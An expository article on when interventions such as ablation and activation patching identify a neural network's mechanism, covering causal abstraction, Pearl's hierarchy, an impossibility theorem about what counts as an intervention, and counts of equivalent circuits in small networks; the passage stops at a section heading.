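# Identifying How a Neural Network Works from Limited Interventions

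## Networks, interventions and what it means to identify a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers propose an account of what the parts of a trained network do, called a mechanistic explanation, and test it by changing values inside the network and observing how the output changes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm the network is thought to carry out, and a "where", the internal parts that carry it out. The problem of identification is whether the tests rule out all but one explanation. Statisticians have long asked the same question about their models. They call a parameter identifiable if the data, under the model's assumptions, are consistent with only one value for it.

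### A network as a chain of computations

A neural network is a sequence of functions, each of which takes in the numbers that the previous one put out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, takes as an example a small one with three functions, which turns an input $X$ into an output

$$Y = f_3(f_2(f_1(X))).$$

The first function turns the input into a list of intermediate numbers, $H_1$. The second turns that list into another one, $H_2$, and the third computes the output from $H_2$. The numbers in the two lists are the activations. Training fixes the three functions, so afterward the same input always gives the same activations and output. Large language models apply many more functions in sequence, and their output is a score for every possible next word, but they can be described in the same way.

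Because the chain is a program, an experimenter can intervene on it by stopping it after $f_1$, overwriting some of the numbers in $H_1$, and letting $f_2$ and $f_3$ run as usual on the altered values. Formally, an intervention replaces one equation in the chain with another, such as "the third unit of $H_2$ equals 0", and leaves the rest unchanged. Biologists and economists can almost never intervene on their systems so precisely.

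The main kinds of intervention differ in which numbers they put into the network, and a real example makes them easier to follow. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be continued with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

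To find out whether a head matters, one can ablate it, that is, remove its contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary number and later layers may rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar as the task sentences but three unrelated names. Every task sentence repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, which the ablation was meant to remove.

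Activation patching puts in values from one particular other run. A typical experiment has a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and a corrupted one, in which the names no longer point to the answer. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, copies the activations of one head over from the clean run, and measures how much of the correct behaviour comes back. If $g$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the margin between the two names, Asiaee defines the recovery as

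$$\frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}},$$

cut off so that it lies between 0 (the patch restores nothing) and 1 (it restores everything).

An interchange intervention uses patching to test a hypothesis about what a part of the network represents. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain group of heads holds the variable "which name occurs twice". For the prompt above, its value is John. To test this, we run the network on a second sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, and copy that group's activations into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the rest of the network should compute with Mary as the repeated name and output "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

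### Circuits and causal abstraction

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the names task that contains 26 attention heads. Counting each head separately at each text position, the circuit includes 1.1% of the total. They tested it by ablating the heads outside it and checking how well the network still performed the task. They proposed that the circuit's algorithm is to find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. One class of heads detects the repetition, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output.

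Finding the 26 heads and saying what they compute are different jobs, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as two phases of research. For the second job there is a formal standard, causal abstraction. It requires two translations. A state map $\tau$ turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and an intervention map $\omega$ turns a change to those variables into a change to the activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ on the algorithm,

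$$\tau(\text{network's state on } x \text{ under } \omega(i)) = \text{algorithm's state on } x \text{ under } i.$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Few explanations of real networks pass this test exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how close they come. The translation often begins with an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that parts of them can stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow in choosing this map.

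### Why the weights do not settle the question

The experimenter often has the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and can read every activation on any prompt and make any intervention by running the program again. In that sense, the low-level mechanism is already known. But the weights don't come with a higher-level description in terms of names and repetitions, and more than one such description may fit.

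Wang and colleagues supply an example almost in passing. In one place they describe the task's algorithm as picking whichever name is not the subject of the last clause, and in another as discarding the repeated name. On every sentence in their data the two rules give the same answer, because the repeated name always is the subject of the last clause. Yet the first rule needs a variable that tracks grammatical role and the second needs one that tracks repetition. Only a look inside the network, or a different kind of sentence, can tell them apart. (Their experiments inside the network favoured repetition.)

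Two descriptions can differ without competing in this way. For example, a computer can be described correctly in terms of transistors or in terms of files. Méloux and colleagues therefore call explanations "incompatible" only if they address the same behaviour with the same strategy of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

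Access can also be partial, and then even the low-level mechanism is in doubt. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built small networks of noisy binary units. Two of the networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, respond to their input in exactly the same way at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit does distinguish them, with odds reaching 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Another network has two units that the experimenter cannot record. Recordings of the remaining units, however long, depend on the hidden pair only through the product of their fidelities (roughly, how reliably each unit passes on its signal), so they cannot distinguish fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 from 0.4 and 0.8. Setting one of the hidden units a single time is enough to distinguish the two cases.

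### Four mechanisms behind one behaviour

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the logic of all these cases. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, and let both hidden units copy it, so that $h_1 = h_2 = x$. The output $y$ depends on the two units through a rule the experimenter does not know. The four candidates are $y = h_1$, $y = h_2$, $y = h_1 \text{ AND } h_2$ (1 only if both units are 1), and $y = h_1 \text{ OR } h_2$ (1 if at least one is).

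The list contains every rule that fits the ordinary runs. A rule for two binary units is a table with four entries, one for each combination of their values. Ordinary runs visit only (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the output equals $x$. The entries for (0, 1) and (1, 0) could each be 0 or 1, which gives four possible rules. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for binary variables without noise: if $m$ table entries never come up in the data, $2^m$ models fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind rules out none of them.

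What each experiment yields under each candidate is easy to work out:

| Experiment | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1$ AND $h_2$ | $h_1$ OR $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run $x = 1$, set both units to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run $x = 0$, set both units to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run $x = 1$, set $h_1$ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run $x = 1$, set $h_2$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

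Varying the input does not distinguish between the possible rules. Also recording the hidden units does not help, because they always equal $x$ whatever the rule. Setting both units to the same value intervenes inside the network, but it does not help either, because it only recreates combinations that already occur in ordinary runs.

Setting $h_1$ to 0 while $x = 1$ is the first experiment that narrows down the candidates. If the output falls to 0, the rule is $h_1$ or AND, and if it stays at 1, the rule is $h_2$ or OR. Either result leaves two candidates, and no single experiment could do better, because a binary output can sort four candidates into at most two groups. A second run with only $h_2$ set to 0 identifies the rule. The outputs of the two runs, in order, are (0, 1) for $h_1$, (1, 0) for $h_2$, (0, 0) for AND and (1, 1) for OR. The runs must be separate because ablating both units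 at once is the experiment in the third row, which rules out none of the candidates.

An experimenter can also finish identifying the mechanism without intervening on $h_2$, by running the network on $x = 0$ and patching $h_1$ with its value from a run on $x = 1$. This puts the units in the combination (1, 0) and gives the same output as ablating $h_2$ at $x = 1$. So an experimenter who can only set $h_1$ to zero is left with two pairs, whereas one who can patch $h_1$ in both directions can identify the whole mechanism.

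A claim about a mechanism can be identifiable even when the whole mechanism is not, and often the experimenter needs only the claim. Suppose the question is whether $h_1$ is needed at $x = 1$, meaning that setting it to 0 changes the output. Ablating $h_1$ changes the output if the network computes $h_1$ or AND, and leaves it unchanged if the network computes $h_2$ or OR. The experiment therefore answers the question without determining which of the two remaining mechanisms is correct.

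In the OR column, neither ablation changes the output at $x = 1$, so a researcher who ablates units one at a time and discards those with no effect would wrongly discard both. Something similar happens in real models. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small, which they named backup name movers, that copy the name to the output when the heads that normally do so are ablated. Unlike the second unit in an OR, which contributes all along, the backup heads take on this role only after an ablation, so the intervention brings out structure that the ordinary computation does not use.

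### The formal definition

Fix a set of candidate mechanisms and a set $I$ of interventions. Each member $i$ of $I$ is a complete recipe: which input to run, which internal values to overwrite and with what, and what to record afterwards. An ordinary run is a recipe that overwrites nothing. Write $R_M(i)$ for the result that follows if the candidate $M$ is the true mechanism. Two candidates are equivalent relative to $I$ when they agree on every recipe in it:

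$$M \sim_I M' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad R_M(i) = R_{M'}(i) \text{ for every } i \in I.$$

The equivalence class $[M]_I$ consists of all the candidates that are equivalent to $M$ in this sense. A claim is a function $q$ that assigns each candidate a value, such as true or false. If $M^*$ is the true mechanism, the claim is identifiable from $I$ when it is constant on the class of $M^*$, that is, when

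$$q(M) = q(M^*) \text{ for every } M \in [M^*]_I.$$

The mechanism itself is identifiable when $M^*$ is alone in its class. In the example, ordinary runs leave all four candidates in one class. Adding the ablation of $h_1$ at $x = 1$ splits them into $\{h_1, \text{AND}\}$ and $\{h_2, \text{OR}\}$. The claim "the output needs $h_1$ at $x = 1$" is constant on each class, since it is true of both rules in the first and false of both in the second. The claim "the output depends on $h_2$" varies within the first class, because it is false of the rule $h_1$ and true of AND.

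Definitions relative to a limited set of interventions predate their use on language models. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, needed one for brains because some interventions that a causal model describes don't correspond to any well-defined experiment in the real world. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, bring the idea to interpretability and illustrate it with two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference between them, but testing them with a magnet does.

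Repeating the permitted experiments cannot narrow the candidates further than the equivalence class, and Khanzadeh and colleagues give a short argument for why. Suppose two candidates fit all the data a learner receives. The data are the same whichever candidate is true, so the learner behaves the same way in both cases. If the two candidates disagree on some fraction of further interventions, the learner's expected error must be at least half that fraction in one of the two cases. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove this impossibility result for learners that only observe, but the reasoning works for any fixed set of interventions on which the two candidates agree.

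What does help is a larger set. Suppose the experimenter gains new recipes, so that $I$ grows to $I'$. Two candidates that agree on everything in $I'$ agree in particular on everything in $I$, and therefore

$$[M]_{I'} \subseteq [M]_I \quad \text{whenever } I \subseteq I'.$$

Enlarging $I$ can split classes but never merge them. Khanzadeh and colleagues also derive this by noting that every intervention that separates a pair of models is still available in the larger set. A claim that was identifiable therefore stays identifiable, though not every new intervention is useful, as the experiment of setting both units together showed.

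Enlarging the set of candidates can make identification harder. Suppose we add a fifth mechanism, in which the output reads $x$ directly and ignores both hidden units. At $x = 1$ it gives 1 when either hidden unit is ablated alone, just like OR, so the two ablations that distinguished the original four candidates are no longer enough. Setting both units to 0 at $x = 1$, which was uninformative before, now separates these two mechanisms, because OR gives 0 and the direct connection gives 1. A proof of identifiability therefore holds only for the candidates it considers. Khanzadeh and colleagues found this problem in image classifiers. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate explanation relied on, their guarantees about interventions on that unit could fail without warning.

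### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to shape the modern theory of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. The first level, association, covers what we can learn about one thing by observing another. The second, intervention, covers what happens if somebody sets a variable to a value. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a case that has already gone one way would have gone if something had been different.

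They use an imaginary drug to show how much the answers can differ between levels. Doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would. The drug looks good because it goes mostly to people who are likely to survive anyway. Among patients who went without it and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. This last figure is counterfactual, and no trial could measure it directly because it concerns people who are already dead.

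Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Finding that certain activations predict refusal establishes an association. Finding that overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses is an intervention result. Asking which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with is a counterfactual question. In the four-mechanism example, $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly under all four rules, but under $y = h_2$ changing $h_1$ has no effect on the output, so even a perfect association does not show that an intervention would have an effect.

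Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps almost always exist. For a given causal model, a level collapses to a lower one if every other model that matches the given model on all the lower-level facts also matches it on all the higher-level facts. By their causal hierarchy theorem, if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a level collapses is zero. Answering a question at one level therefore generally requires information from that level or a higher one. In the terms used above, the higher-level facts vary within the equivalence class that the lower-level facts define.

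*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that observation alone never determines every interventional fact. One reason is that a common source can make variables move together without either of them acting on the other, as $x$ does with $h_1$ and $h_2$. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states a version of this theorem for simplified models of a system, called abstractions. An abstraction that matches the system in observation need not match it under intervention. Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. Assumptions about the underlying model, such as which variables can influence which, often let us infer the effects of interventions from observations.

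Ibeling and Icard point out that the counterfactual level does collapse into the interventional level when a model is fully deterministic. Each intervention then has one definite outcome, and the facts about what would have happened under several interventions are just the list of those outcomes. Such models have probability zero in the theorem, but a network on a fixed input is one of them. To learn what GPT-2 small would have output on the Mary and John prompt without a certain head, one runs the prompt again without the head, whereas nobody can rerun the case of a patient who has died. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the three levels take the same mathematical form even for language models that choose their words partly at random, at least when one conditions only on the variable at the start of the process, though the levels still differ in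 meaning.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, and hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The disagreement is small, because they have in mind interventions that nobody has observed. Since a network is deterministic, running an intervention shows its counterfactual outcome, but nobody could run every intervention. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have $2^{144}$ subsets to ablate, a number with 44 digits, and that ignores the choice of replacement values. For a network, the gap that matters therefore lies mostly within the second level, between the interventions that someone has carried out and the ones that nobody has, or can. An experimenter who may only ablate $h_1$ learns an interventional fact, but whichever of the two pairs it leaves, they still cannot say what ablating $h_2$ would do.

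## When the analyst chooses what counts as an intervention

An analyst can learn something from ablating $h_1$ only if the ablation changes $h_1$ and nothing else. This is easy to ensure in a network because $h_1$ is a number in a running program. In most other systems, the analyst has to judge whether a physical action counts as setting a particular variable, and that judgement can determine the result. The same problem arises in networks when the variable is something like "which name occurs twice", which may not correspond to any single number in the program.

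*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary dialogue about two quantities, A and B. Omar has measured both and wants to know which one causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. After a false start, Omar does something that leaves B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he also intervened on A. On the next attempt A keeps its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

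Her objection has some merit, since tampering with A would spoil the experiment. But she counts an attempt as an intervention on B only if A stays the same, and whether A stays the same is what she was supposed to predict. The prediction "If you set B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, then B will be 5 and A will have its usual distribution" is true whether A causes B or B causes A.

### Actions in the world and interventions in a model

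Jørgensen and colleagues make the problem precise by separating actions from interventions. An action $a$ is something a person does in the world, after which the measured quantities have a probability distribution $P_a$. Doing nothing gives the observational distribution.

Interventions are defined within the model $M$, which is a causal Bayesian network. The network consists of arrows between variables and a conditional distribution for each variable, given the variables whose arrows point to it. An intervention $d$ replaces some of these conditional distributions and keeps the others, which gives a new joint distribution, $P_{M,d}$. Setting B to 5 is usually written $do(B=5)$.

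An interpretation is a rule that connects the two by assigning to each action the interventions, if any, that it counts as. Relative to such a rule, a model is interventionally valid if

$$P_a = P_{M,d} \quad \text{whenever action } a \text{ counts as intervention } d.$$

An experiment refutes the model if its action counts as the intervention $d$ but doesn't produce the distribution the model predicts for $d$. Researchers often don't state which actions count as $d$, even though many actions can correspond to the same value of a variable. For example, a cataract operation can be done at different times of day, by different surgeons and with different equipment.

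The measured effect of an intervention can depend on how the analyst defines the intervention. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of a model that groups two different plans together as "cheap". The two plans may have different effects on whether a claim is accepted, so the effect of a "cheap" plan is ambiguous. One remedy is to define "cheap" as a random mixture of the two. This gives a single effect, but that effect depends on how the mixture weights the two plans.

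### A circular rule

The definition of an intervention inside the model suggests an obvious rule for the world. An action counts as $d$ if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables that $d$ acts on have the conditional distributions that $d$ prescribes.
2. All other variables keep the conditional distributions that the model gives them.
3. The action creates no dependencies that the model's arrows rule out.

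This is roughly Sofia's rule. The three conditions together determine the whole joint distribution, because a Bayesian network's joint distribution is the product of its conditional distributions. An action therefore counts as $d$ exactly when $P_a = P_{M,d}$, so validity requires only that the prediction be correct whenever it is correct. Jørgensen and colleagues call this rule circular. Under it, every model that fits the observational data is interventionally valid.

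Two binary variables are enough to show this. Using probabilities from one of their examples, suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ each equal 1 half the time and agree in 60% of cases. A model in which $Z_1$ causes $Z_2$ fits these data perfectly, and so does one in which $Z_2$ causes $Z_1$. But the models predict different results for $do(Z_2=1)$. Under this intervention, $Z_1$ should still equal 1 half the time if it is the cause, but 60% of the time if it is the effect.

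Suppose an experimenter does something after which $Z_2$ is always 1 and $Z_1$ equals 1 in 60% of cases. This looks like a refutation of the model $Z_1 \to Z_2$. Under the circular rule it isn't one, because $Z_1$ has changed its distribution and the action therefore counts as an intervention on both variables. The opposite result fares no better against the opposite model:

| Result of the action | What it counts as in $Z_1 \to Z_2$ | What it counts as in $Z_2 \to Z_1$ |
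|---|---|---|
| $Z_2$ always 1, $Z_1$ equals 1 in 60% of cases | Setting $Z_2$ to 1 and raising $Z_1$ to 60% | Setting $Z_2$ to 1 |
| $Z_2$ always 1, $Z_1$ equals 1 in 50% of cases | Setting $Z_2$ to 1 | Setting $Z_2$ to 1 and holding $Z_1$ at 50% |

In every cell, the model's prediction for the intervention matches the observed result. It would have matched any other result too, because an intervention on both variables can produce any joint distribution. If the analyst leaves such interventions out of the model, the action does not count as an intervention, so its result still cannot refute the model.

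The two models therefore stay in the same equivalence class no matter how many experiments anyone runs. New experiments could split a class in the earlier example with $h_1$ and $h_2$ because each recipe fixed in advance which values to overwrite. Under the circular rule, an experiment can't be described until its result is known.

### The impossibility result

Jørgensen and colleagues list five properties that a good rule should apparently have. The short names here are only for convenience.

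- *Effectiveness*: an action that counts as an intervention gives the variables intervened on the distributions that the intervention prescribes.
- *Matching*: if an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- *Consistency*: an action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
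- *Stability*: whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the analyst has included in the model.
- *No new dependencies*: an action that creates a dependency which the arrows rule out does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule with the last four properties is the circular rule, at least for actions that change the observed distribution. Effectiveness then follows. No rule that lets experiments refute models can have all five properties.

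To prove this, suppose a rule has the last four properties, and an action $a$ counts as $d$ under it. Because $a$ creates no new dependencies, some intervention $b$ in the model reproduces its result exactly, if necessary by replacing every conditional distribution at once. Once $b$ is added to the interventions under consideration, $a$ counts as $b$ by matching and still counts as $d$ by stability. Consistency then requires the model to predict the same distribution for $d$ as for $b$, and the prediction for $b$ is the observed result. The prediction for $d$ is therefore correct, and since $d$ was arbitrary, the model can never be wrong. Matching also proves the other half, because it makes every action with the result predicted for $d$ count as $d$.

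In the example, suppose someone insists that the first action in the table was simply $do(Z_2=1)$. In the model $Z_1 \to Z_2$, the double intervention fits the result exactly, so by matching, the action also counts as that intervention. But the model predicts 50% for one intervention and 60% for the other, which violates consistency. The action therefore can't be described as $do(Z_2=1)$, and without that description the refutation fails.

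Researchers commonly assume that experiments can refute interventional claims but not counterfactual ones, which are on Pearl's third level. The theorem shows that this assumption requires prior agreement about which experiment carries out which intervention. Refutation is still possible under a rule that lacks just one of the properties.

### What the non-circular rules give up

| What an action may count as | Property given up | What can refute a model |
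|---|---|---|
| Only interventions that cut variables off from their causes | Matching | An action that cuts off some variables and merely alters how others depend on their causes |
| Any intervention whose own variables changed as prescribed, whatever else changed | Consistency | An action that changes several variables at once |
| The intervention it matches or, failing that, the first suitable one on a fixed list | Stability | An action that matches nothing and whose substitute gives a wrong prediction |
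| Interventions, even if the action creates new dependencies | No new dependencies | A new dependency, but only if the model lacks some arrow |
| Only interventions that it carries out in the simplest way | Matching and consistency | The simplest action, if its result differs from the prediction |

The rule that gives up stability is a technical device, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't expect it to be useful. Allowing new dependencies doesn't help much either, because models with an arrow between every pair of variables, such as the two models of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, still cannot fail.

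Under the rule that gives up matching, an action can refute a model of total cholesterol and heart disease. In a stylised version, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. Each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In the observational data, each extra unit of total cholesterol is associated with a half-point increase in the score. An action that raises LDL by one unit also raises total cholesterol by one unit, but raises the score by 2 points. If the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, it refutes a model that predicts a half-point increase. Under the circular rule, the action would also count as an intervention on heart disease, so it would not refute the model.

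One could reply that the problem lies in the variable, since "raise total cholesterol" has no single effect. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under the rule that gives up consistency, neither direction of the arrow yields a model that is valid for interventions on both variables.

Giving up consistency can also lead to the wrong model. In the example with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, this rule treats the first result in the table as a refutation of $Z_1 \to Z_2$, as common sense suggests. But suppose that $Z_1$ really does cause $Z_2$, and that every available action changes both variables in a coordinated way. One sets $Z_2$ to 1 and $Z_1$ to 60%, another sets $Z_2$ to 0 and $Z_1$ to 40%, and two more set $Z_1$ to 1 or 0 while holding $Z_2$ at 50%. These results are exactly what the reversed model predicts for interventions on one variable at a time, so the rule refutes the true model and accepts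 the reversed one.

The last rule in the table comes closest to ordinary practice. Suppose a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and they start exercising hard to offset the damage. The study no longer measures the effect of smoking, because they could have taken it up more simply, without the extra exercise. But "simpler" is hard to define. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person who can go to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions pay 1 and the third pays −1, so a model predicts that going left pays 1 two-thirds of the time. If the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three positions at random, the prediction is correct. If it is to take the fewest steps, the person always ends up at the position that pays −1, which refutes the model.

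In established sciences, researchers usually rely on protocols and background knowledge, rather than a stated rule, to decide whether two procedures count as the same intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this works for language models. A developer could try to make a model more honest with reinforcement learning from human feedback or with constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against written principles. Researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of carrying out the same intervention.

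### Where networks are an exception

Jørgensen and colleagues treat interventions on individual neurons as an exception. The network's program is a causal model whose arrows are the network's connections, and overwriting a neuron's activation is by construction an intervention on that neuron. Even the circular rule causes no problem here, because there is an independent reason to regard one of the models that pass under it as the right one.

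The variables in an explanation about names and repetitions are not neurons, so causal abstraction uses an intervention map, which pairs each change to the algorithm's variables with a change to the activations. In most sciences this only moves the problem down a level, since someone must then decide which actions count as the lower-level interventions, but in a network the regress stops at the neurons. The analyst still chooses the map, however. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network if the state map may use any invertible function.

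Even with a fixed and simple translation, a correct abstraction can give wrong predictions about actions. For example, a variable that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 can be recoded as two binary digits, with 1 as 00 and 4 as 11. The digits look like two independent coin flips, and Jørgensen and colleagues verify that a model with two unconnected coins satisfies a standard definition of abstraction. But the only available actions set the original variable, and therefore both digits. Setting the variable to 1 makes both digits 0. If this counts as an intervention on the second digit, the model wrongly predicts that the first digit will still be random.

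### Two inputs that are always equal

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an even simpler case in which the test of causal abstraction credits the wrong input. Its author is probably Jørgensen, who visited Thomas Icard at Stanford; the post thanks Icard for discussions of the puzzle. The low-level model has two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and computes its output $X_5$ in two steps:

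$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_5 = X_3.$$

A further variable, $X_4$, does not affect the output. The only inputs under consideration are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, but only $X_1$ drives the output. The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, each of which copies the one before:

$$Y_2 = Y_1, \qquad Y_3 = Y_2.$$

If $Y_1$ stands for $X_1$, this is a fair summary of the computation. The post instead lets $Y_1$ stand for $X_2$, with the state map

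$$\tau(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5) = (x_2, x_3, x_5).$$

The test covers interventions on the intermediate variable, and setting $Y_2$ to a value means setting $X_3$ to that value. The translated state of the low-level model should then always match the state of the chain:

| Inputs $(X_1, X_2)$ | Intervention | Low-level model, translated | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
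| (1, 1) | None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | Set $X_3$ to 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Set $X_3$ to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | None | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The first four rows match, as do the two cases not shown, in which $X_3$ is set to the value it already has. So the chain qualifies as an abstraction even though it treats $X_2$ as the cause of the output. The mistake shows up only in the last row, whose input is not among those under consideration. According to the post, similar definitions have the same flaw, including one in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical foundation for this kind of interpretability research.

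Whether an intervention on $Y_1$ exposes the mistake depends on what counts as setting $Y_1$ to 0. Take the input (1, 1). If setting $Y_1$ to 0 means setting only $X_2$ to 0, the output stays at 1 and the chain fails. If it means setting both inputs to 0, the output becomes 0, as the chain predicts, and the explanation passes again. An analyst who thinks of the two inputs as one unit would find the second choice natural, and it is the only one available on the permitted inputs.

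The replies to the post accept the example but disagree about what it proves. One commenter points out that an abstraction's validity always depends on the inputs considered. The post's author agrees and gives a general construction. If an abstraction has passed on inputs 1 to $n$, one can define another low-level model that gives the same outputs on those inputs but a different one on input $n+1$. The abstraction is still valid for the new model on the tested inputs but fails on input $n+1$. The author finds this unsurprising and says the puzzle is that the chain misdescribes the computation even on the inputs where its predictions are correct.

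A commenter suggests that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, in this case $x_1 = x_2$. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but fail on inputs designed to break them, and explanations of the typical case are still worth allowing. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) finds such conditions by searching for groups of inputs within which every interchange intervention gives the predicted result. On the puzzle, the outcome would depend on which variables are interchanged. Swapping only $X_3$ between the two runs reveals no error, but swapping $X_2$, as the supposed value of $Y_1$, does, because the output doesn't change to match it.

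The author answers that the condition $x_1 = x_2$ is enough for correct predictions, but does not make the chain a good mechanistic explanation on those inputs. This seems right, because the condition applies equally to the version that credits $X_1$ and the version that credits $X_2$, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Knowing the condition does help the reader choose a further experiment, which is one where $x_1 \neq x_2$.

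Likewise, both rules for the Mary and John task predict the right answers when the repeated name is the subject of the last clause, so we can't tell from those cases which rule GPT-2 small follows.

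## When every explanation of a small network is listed and tested

Wang and colleagues could not find out how many other circuits in GPT-2 small would have passed the same tests as their 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task, because there are far too many possible circuits to try. A computer can try every circuit in a network with only a few units. Méloux and colleagues did this to see whether the criteria that interpretability researchers already use identify only one explanation, and found that many explanations met the criteria in every setting they examined.

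### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each unit applies a simple function to a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. The networks learned logical functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways. In the circuit-first strategy, they find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. To interpret the circuit, they assign a logic gate to each unit. The assignment is consistent if each unit's activations can be labelled 0 or 1 so that every gate is correct on every input. For example,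 a unit interpreted as AND must be labelled 1 exactly when both units it reads are labelled 1.

The algorithm-first strategy begins with a proposed algorithm, such as "compute OR and NAND of the inputs, then apply AND to the results", where NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The researcher then looks for places in the network that could hold the intermediate variables. A mapping from variables to places passes if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

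### How many explanations pass

The XOR network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ ways to choose which ones to keep, few enough for a computer to check them all. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total.

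The algorithm-first search covered only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect mappings that were also minimal, meaning they used no more of the network than necessary. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and a single algorithm fitted it in several places, so neither the algorithm nor its location was identifiable.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The number fell when they trained one network on several logical functions at once. They also found 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits.

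These results suggest that more explanations fit a network when it has more capacity than its task requires. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, reports similar findings. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Networks trained on simpler tasks converged on a single causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits. The methods tested for making networks sparse, such as a penalty on large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

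### Which explanations conflict

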